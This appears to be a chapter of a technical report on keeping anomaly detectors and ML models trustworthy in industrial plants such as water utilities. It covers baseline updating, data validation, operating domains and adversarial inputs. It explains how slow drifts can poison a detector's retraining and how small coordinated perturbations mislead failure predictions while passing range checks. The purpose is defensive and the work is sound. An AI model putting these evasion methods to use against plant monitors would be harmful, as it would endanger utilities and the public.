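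Excluding only the readings that raised an alarm is less strict than pausing the whole update. *Real-time, Adaptive Radiological Anomaly Detection and Isotope Identification Using Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) describes a radiation detector that retrains every ten minutes on the latest hour of readings that raised no alarm. This suits a mobile detector, whose background changes as it moves. In the tank, the same rule would discard every reading above 84 cm on the first day but keep those just below. With the 2 cm margin, the boundary would rise to about 86 cm that night and 88 cm the next, so the new set value would cause alarms for only two days. The slow attack would still go unnoticed, because none of its readings would raise an alarm.

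*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) instead recommends pausing the alarms when a separate check detects a change of regime, retraining on the new normal data and resuming. This avoids many false alarms, but an attacker who can imitate a change of regime would switch off the detector and supply the data it retrains on.

Some limits should therefore stay fixed under every policy. The engineers calculated earlier that an alarm at 90 cm leaves 15 minutes to close the valve by hand. If no update can move the boundary above 90 cm, the attacker who raises the set value by 2 cm a day causes an alarm on the fifth day, when the water is still far below the rim. Comparing each night's boundary with the original one would also reveal the steady increase.

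For updates that a person approves, Wheeler (1996), in *When Do I Recalculate My Limits?*, passes on four questions from Perry Regier of Dow Chemical:

1. Do the data behave in a distinctly different way from before?
2. Does anyone know the reason?
3. Is the new behaviour desirable?
4. Do people intend and expect it to continue?

New limits are justified only if the answer to all four questions is yes. The operators' new set value and the recalibrated sensor both pass. The worn pump fails the third question, so the utility should repair it rather than accept its longer cycle as normal. The attacker's change fails the second question because no work order explains it.

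Wheeler also says that limits begin to stabilise with 15 to 20 values and hardly need revising after 50. With 27 filling cycles a day, the engineers would have 50 new peak levels within two days. Until then, if the spread hasn't changed, they can keep the old spread and move the centre of the range. This raises the tank's upper limit by 5 cm to 89 cm, just below the fixed limit of 90 cm.

Human approval takes time. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the nine-agency guidance described earlier, suggests sending an AI system's recommendations through the plant's existing change management process. That produces a record but may be slow. According to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), correcting a deployed model can take weeks to months in regulated manufacturing, partly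 because the quality engineers who see its errors can't retrain it. In that paper's image inspection system, a quality engineer can mark a flagged image as normal or defective, and the correction takes effect immediately. If an attack detector worked the same way, one mistaken click would make it treat an attack as normal, so a second person should probably confirm each correction.

### A screen for stale baselines

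In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of the dilemma. They used saved residuals from five detectors on each of the SWaT, WADI and HAI datasets, giving fifteen detector-dataset pairs. Four of the detectors (GDN, FuSAGNet, TranAD and NSIBF) use neural networks, and the fifth, GeCo, learns an equation for each signal.

In this study, each reading's score is half the squared Mahalanobis distance of its residuals from those in the training record. The baseline is therefore the mean and covariance of the training residuals. Updating the baseline changes these two values but not the detector.

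On SWaT, the baseline from the training data fit later normal data poorly for most detectors. Shi and colleagues set a limit at the 99th percentile of the scores from normal training data, so about 1% of later normal readings should exceed it. With the four neural detectors, 78.3 to 80.3% exceeded it, compared with only 1.3% with GeCo. The researchers don't identify what changed in the plant. GeCo may have performed better because a tank's water balance still holds when its usual levels change.

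Their screen for a stale baseline needs no attack labels:

1. Divide the later recording into one-hour blocks.
2. Find the median score in each block.
3. Divide it by half the number of residuals, which is the average score to expect if the baseline is right.
4. Take the median of the results.

If the screen's result is below 3, the engineers should keep the baseline. If it is above 10, they should investigate an update. Between 3 and 10, the screen is inconclusive. With 50 residuals, for example, the average score should be 25. If the second step typically gives 500, the screen's result is 20, which suggests an update. Using medians keeps short attacks from affecting the result, but an attack lasting most of the recording would raise it, as drift does.

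Shi and colleagues compared baselines by AUC, the area under a curve. The curve plots the share of attack readings flagged against the share of normal readings flagged at each alarm limit. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. If two attack readings score 5 and 9 and three normal readings score 2, 4 and 6, the attack reading is higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the AUC reaches 1 when every attack reading scores higher than every normal one.

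Hourly updates relearned the baseline from a 12-hour window that ended an hour earlier. An update was skipped if more than 20% of the previous hour's readings had unusually high scores, but after 24 skips in a row, the next update could run anyway.

| Update policy | Mean AUC, all 15 pairs | Mean AUC, 12 pairs without GDN | Pairs better / worse by at least 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.751 | 0.759 | – |
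| Always | 0.759 | 0.747 | 4 / 9 |
| Only where the screen advises it | 0.809 | 0.805 | 4 / 2 |

The column without GDN is the fairer test, because Shi and colleagues used the three GDN results to choose the limits of 3 and 10. Updating lowered AUC for all eight pairs whose baseline the screen would have kept, and raised it for four of the seven pairs the screen flagged.

A few cases account for much of the average gains. Nearly all of the gain over never updating comes from three detectors on WADI, whose AUC rose by between 0.204 and 0.335. About half of the gain over always updating comes from not updating GeCo on SWaT, where an update would have lowered its AUC from 0.887 to 0.518. No pair scored between 1.94 and 62.5 on the screen, so we can't tell from this experiment whether 3 and 10 are good limits.

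### Updates that absorbed an attack

SWaT's longest attack lasts about ten hours and accounts for about 70% of the attack readings in this test. A 12-hour window can include most of it. FuSAGNet's AUC fell from 0.848 to 0.709 when its baseline was relearned every hour without exception, but rose to 0.920 with the pauses in relearning. TranAD's AUC fell from 0.428 to 0.391 with or without the pauses.

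The table below shows the effect on alarms. Each cell gives the share of SWaT's attack readings that raised an alarm, followed by the share of normal readings that did.

| Detector | Old baseline, old limit | Old baseline, limit from recent data | Updated baseline with pauses, limit from recent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93.3% / 79.6% | 16.4% / 10.4% | 35.1% / 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 94.6% / 79.2% | 19.5% / 2.0% | 71.2% / 1.4% |
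| TranAD | 93.4% / 78.3% | 1.0% / 2.2% | 7.1% / 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 94.1% / 80.3% | 71.1% / 3.3% | 40.2% / 4.7% |
| GeCo | 68.8% / 1.3% | 16.2% / 0.7% | 5.2% / 1.2% |

With the old baseline and limit, the neural detectors flagged most attack readings only because they flagged most readings of any kind. Updating removed most of the false alarms, but usually most of the detections too, probably because the attacks raised the limit. The recent limit is the 99th percentile of 12 hours of scores, and 1% of 12 hours is about seven minutes. Once the window contains more than seven minutes of high attack scores, the limit falls within their range. The pauses don't prevent this because they freeze the baseline but not the limit.

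Without any update, GeCo did about as well as FuSAGNet did after the best update in the table. If operators expect a plant's usual levels to shift, choosing a detector with stable residuals may be safer than updating a less stable one.

Shi and colleagues applied the screen to the complete recording, but an operator would have to decide partway through. As a next step, the researchers suggest a version that uses only recent data. They also tried the screen on two other datasets. On BATADAL it indicated keeping the baseline, and updates changed the AUC by at most 0.055 in either direction. On NoBOOM, which contains faults in a batch distillation plant rather than attacks, it indicated updating in 17 recordings. Updating improved results in five of these, worsened them in eight and hardly changed them in four. The batches were short, so the window was ten minutes instead of 12 hours, and it's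 unclear from this test whether the process or the window caused the failure.

### Learning only from normal readings

Much of the recent work on safe updates tries to select normal readings more carefully. *CANDI* (2026) looks for likely false alarms that are worth learning from, and updates only a small add-on while leaving the original detector unchanged. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) also aims to adapt to new normal data without learning from anomalies, but for tabular data rather than time series. The same problem arises in intrusion detection on computer logs, where *METANOIA* (2025) reports that simply adding continuous learning to existing detectors weakens them.

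Better selection solves only part of the problem. In *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let an autoencoder keep learning while it was in use. One version learned from readings that scored below a threshold, and another learned only from readings labelled "normal", although no working plant would have such labels. They compared both with an unchanged detector in 180 settings, which combined nine groups of datasets, four ways of running the updates and five random seeds. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve and counted an improvement of more than half a percentage point as a clear gain.

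The threshold version made a clear gain in 27 settings, and the version with perfect labels did so in 90. Neither did in the other 90. With perfect labels, the average gain was 12 percentage points on SWaT and 33 on the PUMP dataset, but the detector lost 9 points on the Daphnet dataset. In a smaller test of 45 settings, a selection rule similar to CANDI's made a clear gain in 13, compared with 10 for the plain threshold.

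The updates reduced the autoencoder's error on the selected data in every setting, even where detection didn't improve. Shi and colleagues saw something similar when they adjusted GDN to predict normal HAI data better. Its error fell by 27.3%, but its average precision, which summarises precision across different levels of recall, fell from 0.573 to 0.452 when they relearned the baseline for the adjusted model. When they kept the old baseline, average precision rose to 0.593. A smaller error on normal data is therefore poor evidence that an updated detector still finds attacks. Before switching to a new baseline, engineers could test it on a few recorded or simulated manipulations, such as a frozen level reading and a slow ramp.

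### Update schedules in working plants

Published schedules for updating baselines range from almost never to weekly. In a case study from ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, models built on 2018 data from a plant that makes water for injections could still identify the chosen anomalies in data from the first half of 2020. This result is encouraging for fixed baselines, but it provides little evidence about false alarms.

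*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a system that checks each factory weekly. It retrains when performance drops, after maintenance or new tooling, or once enough new data have accumulated. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) favours frequent scheduled retraining over waiting for signs of drift, because five years of data showed irregular shifts after supply disruptions. Both papers concern production and product quality, where nobody is trying to get bad data into the training record. A water utility that copied their schedules would give an intruder regular opportunities to insert bad data.

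The most detailed record is in EPA's *Water Security Initiative* (2014), which describes how Cincinnati's water utility used software called CANARY to look for contamination, rather than hacked controllers, at 15 points in its pipe network. CANARY's developers set the first baseline from three months of data. The project then changed the detector six times between May 2008 and March 2010. Monthly alerts fell from 154 at the start of the evaluation to 19 at the end.

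Most of these changes corrected a poor initial setup rather than drift. The original settings treated a chlorine change of 0.01 mg per litre as meaningful, but ordinary sensor noise was larger than that, so the utility raised the value to 0.1. It also removed the organic carbon readings of eight stations from the analysis because the sensors were unreliable. Alerts therefore fell partly because the utility was monitoring fewer signals.

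The utility encountered real drift at one pumping station. As a newer station nearby took over more of the flow, low pressure and intermittent flow made the sensor readings increasingly erratic. Relearning the baseline would have included the erratic readings in the normal range. Instead, the utility moved the sensors to the newer station, which cost $3,108 and took about 40 hours of work.

In another of the six changes, in May 2009, the utility restored sensitivity settings that someone had unintentionally altered while installing new software. The known good state that CISA advises plants to keep should therefore include the detector's baseline and boundary values.

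## Checking the inputs of an AI model against its training range

Boundary values can also protect a model that uses process data, such as one that predicts how many days remain before a pump fails. The prediction is less trustworthy when an input falls outside these values, whatever the reason.

Suppose a utility trains two models to predict how many days a pump has left, using records from similar pumps whose vibration ranged from 1 to 3 mm a second. Pumps vibrating at 1 mm a second had about 400 days left, and those at 3 had about 200. One model is a straight line and the other is a random forest, which averages training examples. On readings held back from the same records, both are wrong by 10 days on average. When a pump starts vibrating at 4.5 mm a second, the line predicts 50 days. The random forest predicts about 200, because it can't go below the lowest value in its training data.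 The held-back readings included no pump like this one, so the models' equal errors on them don't show which prediction is closer.

### Recording the range and comparing new inputs

Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues at Google argue for such checks in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019). They warn that errors in the input data can cancel any gains in a model's speed and accuracy, and they want engineers to treat the data as a production asset.

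The work starts when the engineers build the model. For each input, they record its type and unit, its range, how often it is missing and how it relates to other inputs. The ranges can come from any of the methods for single signals described earlier. For an adjustable pump, the record might look like this:

| Input while the pump runs | Type | Training range | Missing | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
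| Flow | Number, litres a minute | 10 to 30 | 0.5% | Above zero whenever the pump is on |
| Power | Number, watts | 12 to 340 | 0.5% | About 100 × (flow ÷ 20)³ |
| Vibration | Number, mm a second | 1 to 3 | 2% | None recorded |
| Pump state | On or off | Both | 0% | Agrees with the last command |

Once the model is in use, software compares each new input with this record. It can check type, range and relationships immediately, but it has to measure the missing-value rate over a longer period, such as a day. This rate matters because the range check doesn't detect gaps that have been filled. If 20% of a day's vibration readings are missing and the software fills them with the training average, the filled values all pass, but the prediction moves towards that of an average pump.

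There are three ways to respond to an input that fails the check. The software can reject it and make no prediction, which suits a power reading of −50 watts. It can make the prediction but flag it for an engineer, which suits a vibration of 3.1. Or the plant can fall back to a method that doesn't use the model, and the nine agencies' guidance advises setting thresholds for this in advance. For pump maintenance, the fallback could be servicing the pump after a fixed number of running hours. If a model controls the tank's valve, the fallback could be the old rule of opening it at 50 cm and closing it at 80 cm.

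However, the old rule needs a true level reading. If an attacker has falsified the level sensor, switching from the model to the rule still leaves the plant running on false data. An attacker could also send impossible values to force the switch, so the plant must be able to run safely on the old rule for as long as the problem lasts.

False alarms are a problem here too. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports a case study at a large technology company in which a newer validation method improved precision by an average factor of 2.1 over an earlier one. At that rate, if one in five of the earlier method's alarms had been correct, about two in five of the newer method's would be.

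### Operating domains in aviation

Safety engineers instead define the conditions in which a system should work before they train it, and they call these conditions the operational design domain. In the second issue of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to define the domain's parameters and their ranges. The range of one parameter may depend on the value of another, and specialists should review both the ranges and the dependencies. In operation, the system should be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the domain in both range and distribution, and it should record the results.

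A domain can be wrong even if the monitoring works correctly. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a take-off system specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. The engineers have too little data from below sea level, so they limit the model to altitudes of zero and above. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the check would reject legitimate inputs until someone widened the specification.

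Two other errors in their example pass a range check. A scaling error turns an altitude of 20,000 feet, which is outside the domain, into 2,000 feet, which is inside it. The specification also leaves out air temperature, so the model receives speeds and altitudes within its training range, but at temperatures its training data didn't cover. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing independent inputs to find the scaling error. The missing parameter may be impossible to detect in operation because nobody is measuring air temperature.

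Both errors can occur at a water plant. If a replacement flow meter reports US gallons but the model expects litres, the model receives a flow of 76 litres a minute as 20, which is an ordinary value. If the training data came only from winter, warm water may affect a pump's vibration, and none of the model's inputs would indicate the cause.

Engineers can also derive the domain from recorded data, but a simple shape drawn around the data may enclose conditions that never occurred. The adjustable pump draws about 12 watts at 10 litres a minute, 100 at 20 and 340 at 30. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data, includes the straight line between the lowest and highest of these points. A check based on the hull therefore accepts 175 watts at 20 litres a minute, although this is about 75 watts above normal and may mean the pump is jamming.

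Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, avoid this by measuring how close a new input is to each recorded one. The closeness is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the values as follows:

membership = 1 − product of (1 − closeness) over all recorded points

If an input has a closeness of 0.6 to one point, 0.5 to another and almost 0 to the rest, its membership is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The input counts as inside the domain if its membership reaches a threshold, which Christensen and colleagues set from held-out normal data with the conformal method described earlier. If they know of conditions that should be outside the domain, they reduce the influence of nearby recorded points until those conditions fall outside it.

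This follows curved relationships much better than a hull does, but it depends even more on the recorded data. The domain excludes a legitimate filter wash that nobody recorded and includes an attack that the engineers mistook for normal operation.

### Three ways an input can be wrong

An input is out of range if at least one value is outside the limits for that signal. It is out of distribution if each value is allowed but the combination is unlikely, such as 175 watts at 20 litres a minute. Many researchers also use "out of distribution" for inputs with values outside the range. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make the model give a wrong answer. The first two terms depend on how the input compares with the training data, while the third depends on the attacker's purpose and the particular model.

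An adversarial input may therefore be neither out of range nor out of distribution. Suppose another pump model reads the vibration in 100 frequency bands, each standardised and, to keep the arithmetic simple, independent of the others. The model adds 3 days to its prediction for each standard deviation in half of the bands and subtracts 3 days in the other half. An attacker raises the first half by 0.2 standard deviations and lowers the second half by the same amount. The prediction rises by:

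100 × 0.2 × 3 = 60 days

A pump with 30 days left now appears to have 90. If the bands follow normal distributions, the share of readings outside a limit of three standard deviations rises only from 0.27% to 0.32%. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of the whole set rises from 100 to 104, still below the limit of about 144 that would give a 0.27% false alarm rate. The attack works because the small changes all push the prediction in the same direction, and the distance measure gives no special weight to that combination of changes.

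The limit still restricts the attacker, but far too loosely to prevent the failure of a pump with 30 days left. Shifting each band by 0.66 standard deviations would bring the average distance up to the limit and add about 200 days to the prediction.

### Three monitors on runway images

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested how well input checks predict the errors of a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operating domain. The second checked whether four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, were within their training ranges. The third compared values inside the model with those from correct detections in training.

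The model made an error on about 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The table converts the results to shares of the images that the model got wrong and right:

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Values inside the model | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

Together the monitors rejected 41% of all images and caught 48% of the errors. This is a small improvement over rejecting the same number of images at random, which would have caught 41% of the errors. The two input checks did barely better than chance, while the monitor inside the model was more selective. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many usable images for safety-critical use.

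The input checks are still useful for flagging images from outside the operating domain. The model may classify such an image correctly, but nobody has shown that it is reliable there. When Dario and colleagues added noise to the images, the check on image properties rejected every image that the model got wrong, along with almost all the others. With a moderate "frosted" blur, it rejected only about 16% of the images that the model got wrong, presumably because that blur changed the four properties less.

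None of these tests included an attacker. Dario and colleagues classify adversarial inputs as errors within the training distribution and rely on the monitor inside the model to detect them, since the input checks aren't designed to do so.

### Misleading a failure prediction

Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019) had tried such attacks on failure predictions several years earlier. In *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning enabled Predictive Analytics*, they found that false data from even a few sensors could strongly distort predictions of a jet engine's remaining life.

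In *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics* (Mode and Hoque, 2020), two of the same researchers calculated the changes, whereas their earlier work had used randomly generated noise. They used NASA's simulated data for 100 engines with 21 sensors, seven of which never changed. One method works out whether raising or lowering each reading would increase the model's error, then moves every reading by the same amount in the harmful direction:

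altered reading = reading + ε × direction

Here ε is the size of the change and the direction is +1 or −1. This is the attack on the 100 frequency bands, applied to a neural network. A second method takes many smaller steps and recalculates the direction at each step, which keeps the altered data closer to the original.

When Mode and Hoque altered the input data, all three neural networks they tested gave wrong predictions. Data altered to mislead one network often misled the others, so an attacker may not need a copy of the utility's model. However, their illustrations used an ε of 0.3 on normalised readings. If that scale runs from 0 to 1, the change is nearly a third of a sensor's range, and a limit on how fast readings can change might catch it.

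In *DODEM* (2023), Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli added a detector in front of a similar engine model. If the detector classified an input as altered, the system used a version of the model trained on altered data. Otherwise it used the ordinary version, which was more accurate on clean data. The better of two detectors, a local outlier factor, had an average F2 score of 89%. F2 is like F1 but gives more weight to recall. The attacks targeted the prediction model rather than the detector, so this score doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about both. The local outlier factor was also among the detectors that degraded most when Ozbek and colleagues contaminated the training data.

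In a more recent test, Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues deliberately kept the altered values within valid ranges, so a plain range check could not have caught them. For *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* (2025), they trained six anomaly detectors on data from electric-vehicle charging and from a simulated clean room. They gave the attacker the data but not the detectors, so the attacker had to build a substitute model and practise on it.

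On the charging data, under one of the four attacks, a random forest's detection rate fell from 91% to 83% with an ε of 0.11 and to 68% with an ε of 0.31. A small neural network's rate fell less, from 93% to 89% and 78%. The existing methods for detecting altered inputs failed when the defender knew neither the model nor the attack. Training on a few slightly altered examples helped considerably and took little computation. Meskini and colleagues did not test statistical comparisons with the training data, because sensor drift and changing conditions make them less effective in industrial settings.

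### Finding the manipulated sensor

If an attacker controls only some of the sensors, leaving sensors out of the model's input can reveal which ones are compromised. Kurniawan, Ohsita and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models*, trained a model that still works when some of its inputs are missing. It classifies the situation using every sensor, then repeats the classification, each time leaving out one group of sensors that an attacker might compromise together. If the probability of the original answer changes sharply when a group is missing, the method marks that group as suspicious.

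The detection method was tested on a system that recognises activities such as walking or cycling from devices on a person's chest, wrist and ankle. It found most of the manipulated sensors (average recall 0.92), but more than a quarter of those it flagged had not been manipulated (average precision 0.72). One likely reason is that a genuine sensor can also determine the system's output. For example, the wrist device may be the only one that clearly shows a person lifting their arms.

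The attacker can't easily avoid this test, because an attack succeeds only if the false readings change the prediction. After finding a suspect sensor, the system can keep running without it, though possibly less accurately. For the pump, the method would need enough independent evidence of wear from the remaining sensors. If only one vibration sensor shows the wear, removing it changes the prediction whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

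### Tramèr's argument about detection

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an altered input is nearly as hard as classifying it correctly, even though a detector only has to reject the input.

He considers a classifier that can also reject inputs. It is robust at distance ε if it classifies a genuine input correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or still classifies it correctly. From any such detector, one can build a classifier that never needs to refuse and is robust at half the distance:

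1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives an answer, use that answer.
2. If it rejects the input, search all inputs within ε ÷ 2 for one that it accepts.
3. Use the detector's answer for that input.

Suppose a healthy pump draws 100 watts and the detector is robust at a distance of 20 watts. An attacker changes the reading to 108, and the detector rejects it. The new classifier then searches between 98 and 118 watts for a value the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the detector accepts the genuine reading of 100. Any other accepted value in that range is within 20 watts of 100, so the detector must classify it as healthy too, and the new classifier gets the right answer. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at half the distance can be turned into a detector robust at the full distance.

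The proof assumes that the size of a change is a proper distance, for which going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. It also assumes that the attacker stays within ε of a genuine input. The detector must accept genuine inputs and classify them correctly, which rules out a detector that rejects everything. The least realistic premise is that computing time doesn't matter, because searching every nearby input is usually infeasible for a neural network.

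Tramèr uses the theorem to judge whether published claims about detectors are plausible. It doesn't give engineers a usable classifier or prove that good detectors are impossible. He argues that a lack of data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers, so a classifier far better than the best known ones would be surprising, even if it were slow. The results claimed for 12 of 14 published detectors implied such a classifier. For one, the claimed accuracy was 75% on images at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier that reaches 75% at 1.45 without rejecting any images. The best classifier at the time reached 30% at that distance. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, not ones designed to evade them, and other researchers later broke many of them.

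This argument mostly doesn't apply to range checks, which only look for values far from the training data, such as a power reading of −50 watts, and don't have to catch every harmful change near a genuine input. The theorem is also about sorting inputs into classes, so it fits a model that predicts whether a pump will fail within 30 days better than one that predicts the exact number of days. Tramèr leaves open what happens when the size of a change isn't a proper distance, as with a patch stuck onto part of an image.

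The theorem also doesn't show that detection and correction are always hard. The number of falsified sensors is a proper distance, so the argument applies to three separate meters on one pipe. Ignoring noise, genuine readings all match. If an attacker falsifies one or two meters, the three readings can't all match, so comparing them reveals the attack. If only one is false, the other two still give the right flow. Detection therefore works for up to two false meters and correction for one, consistent with the theorem, and the search takes almost no time.
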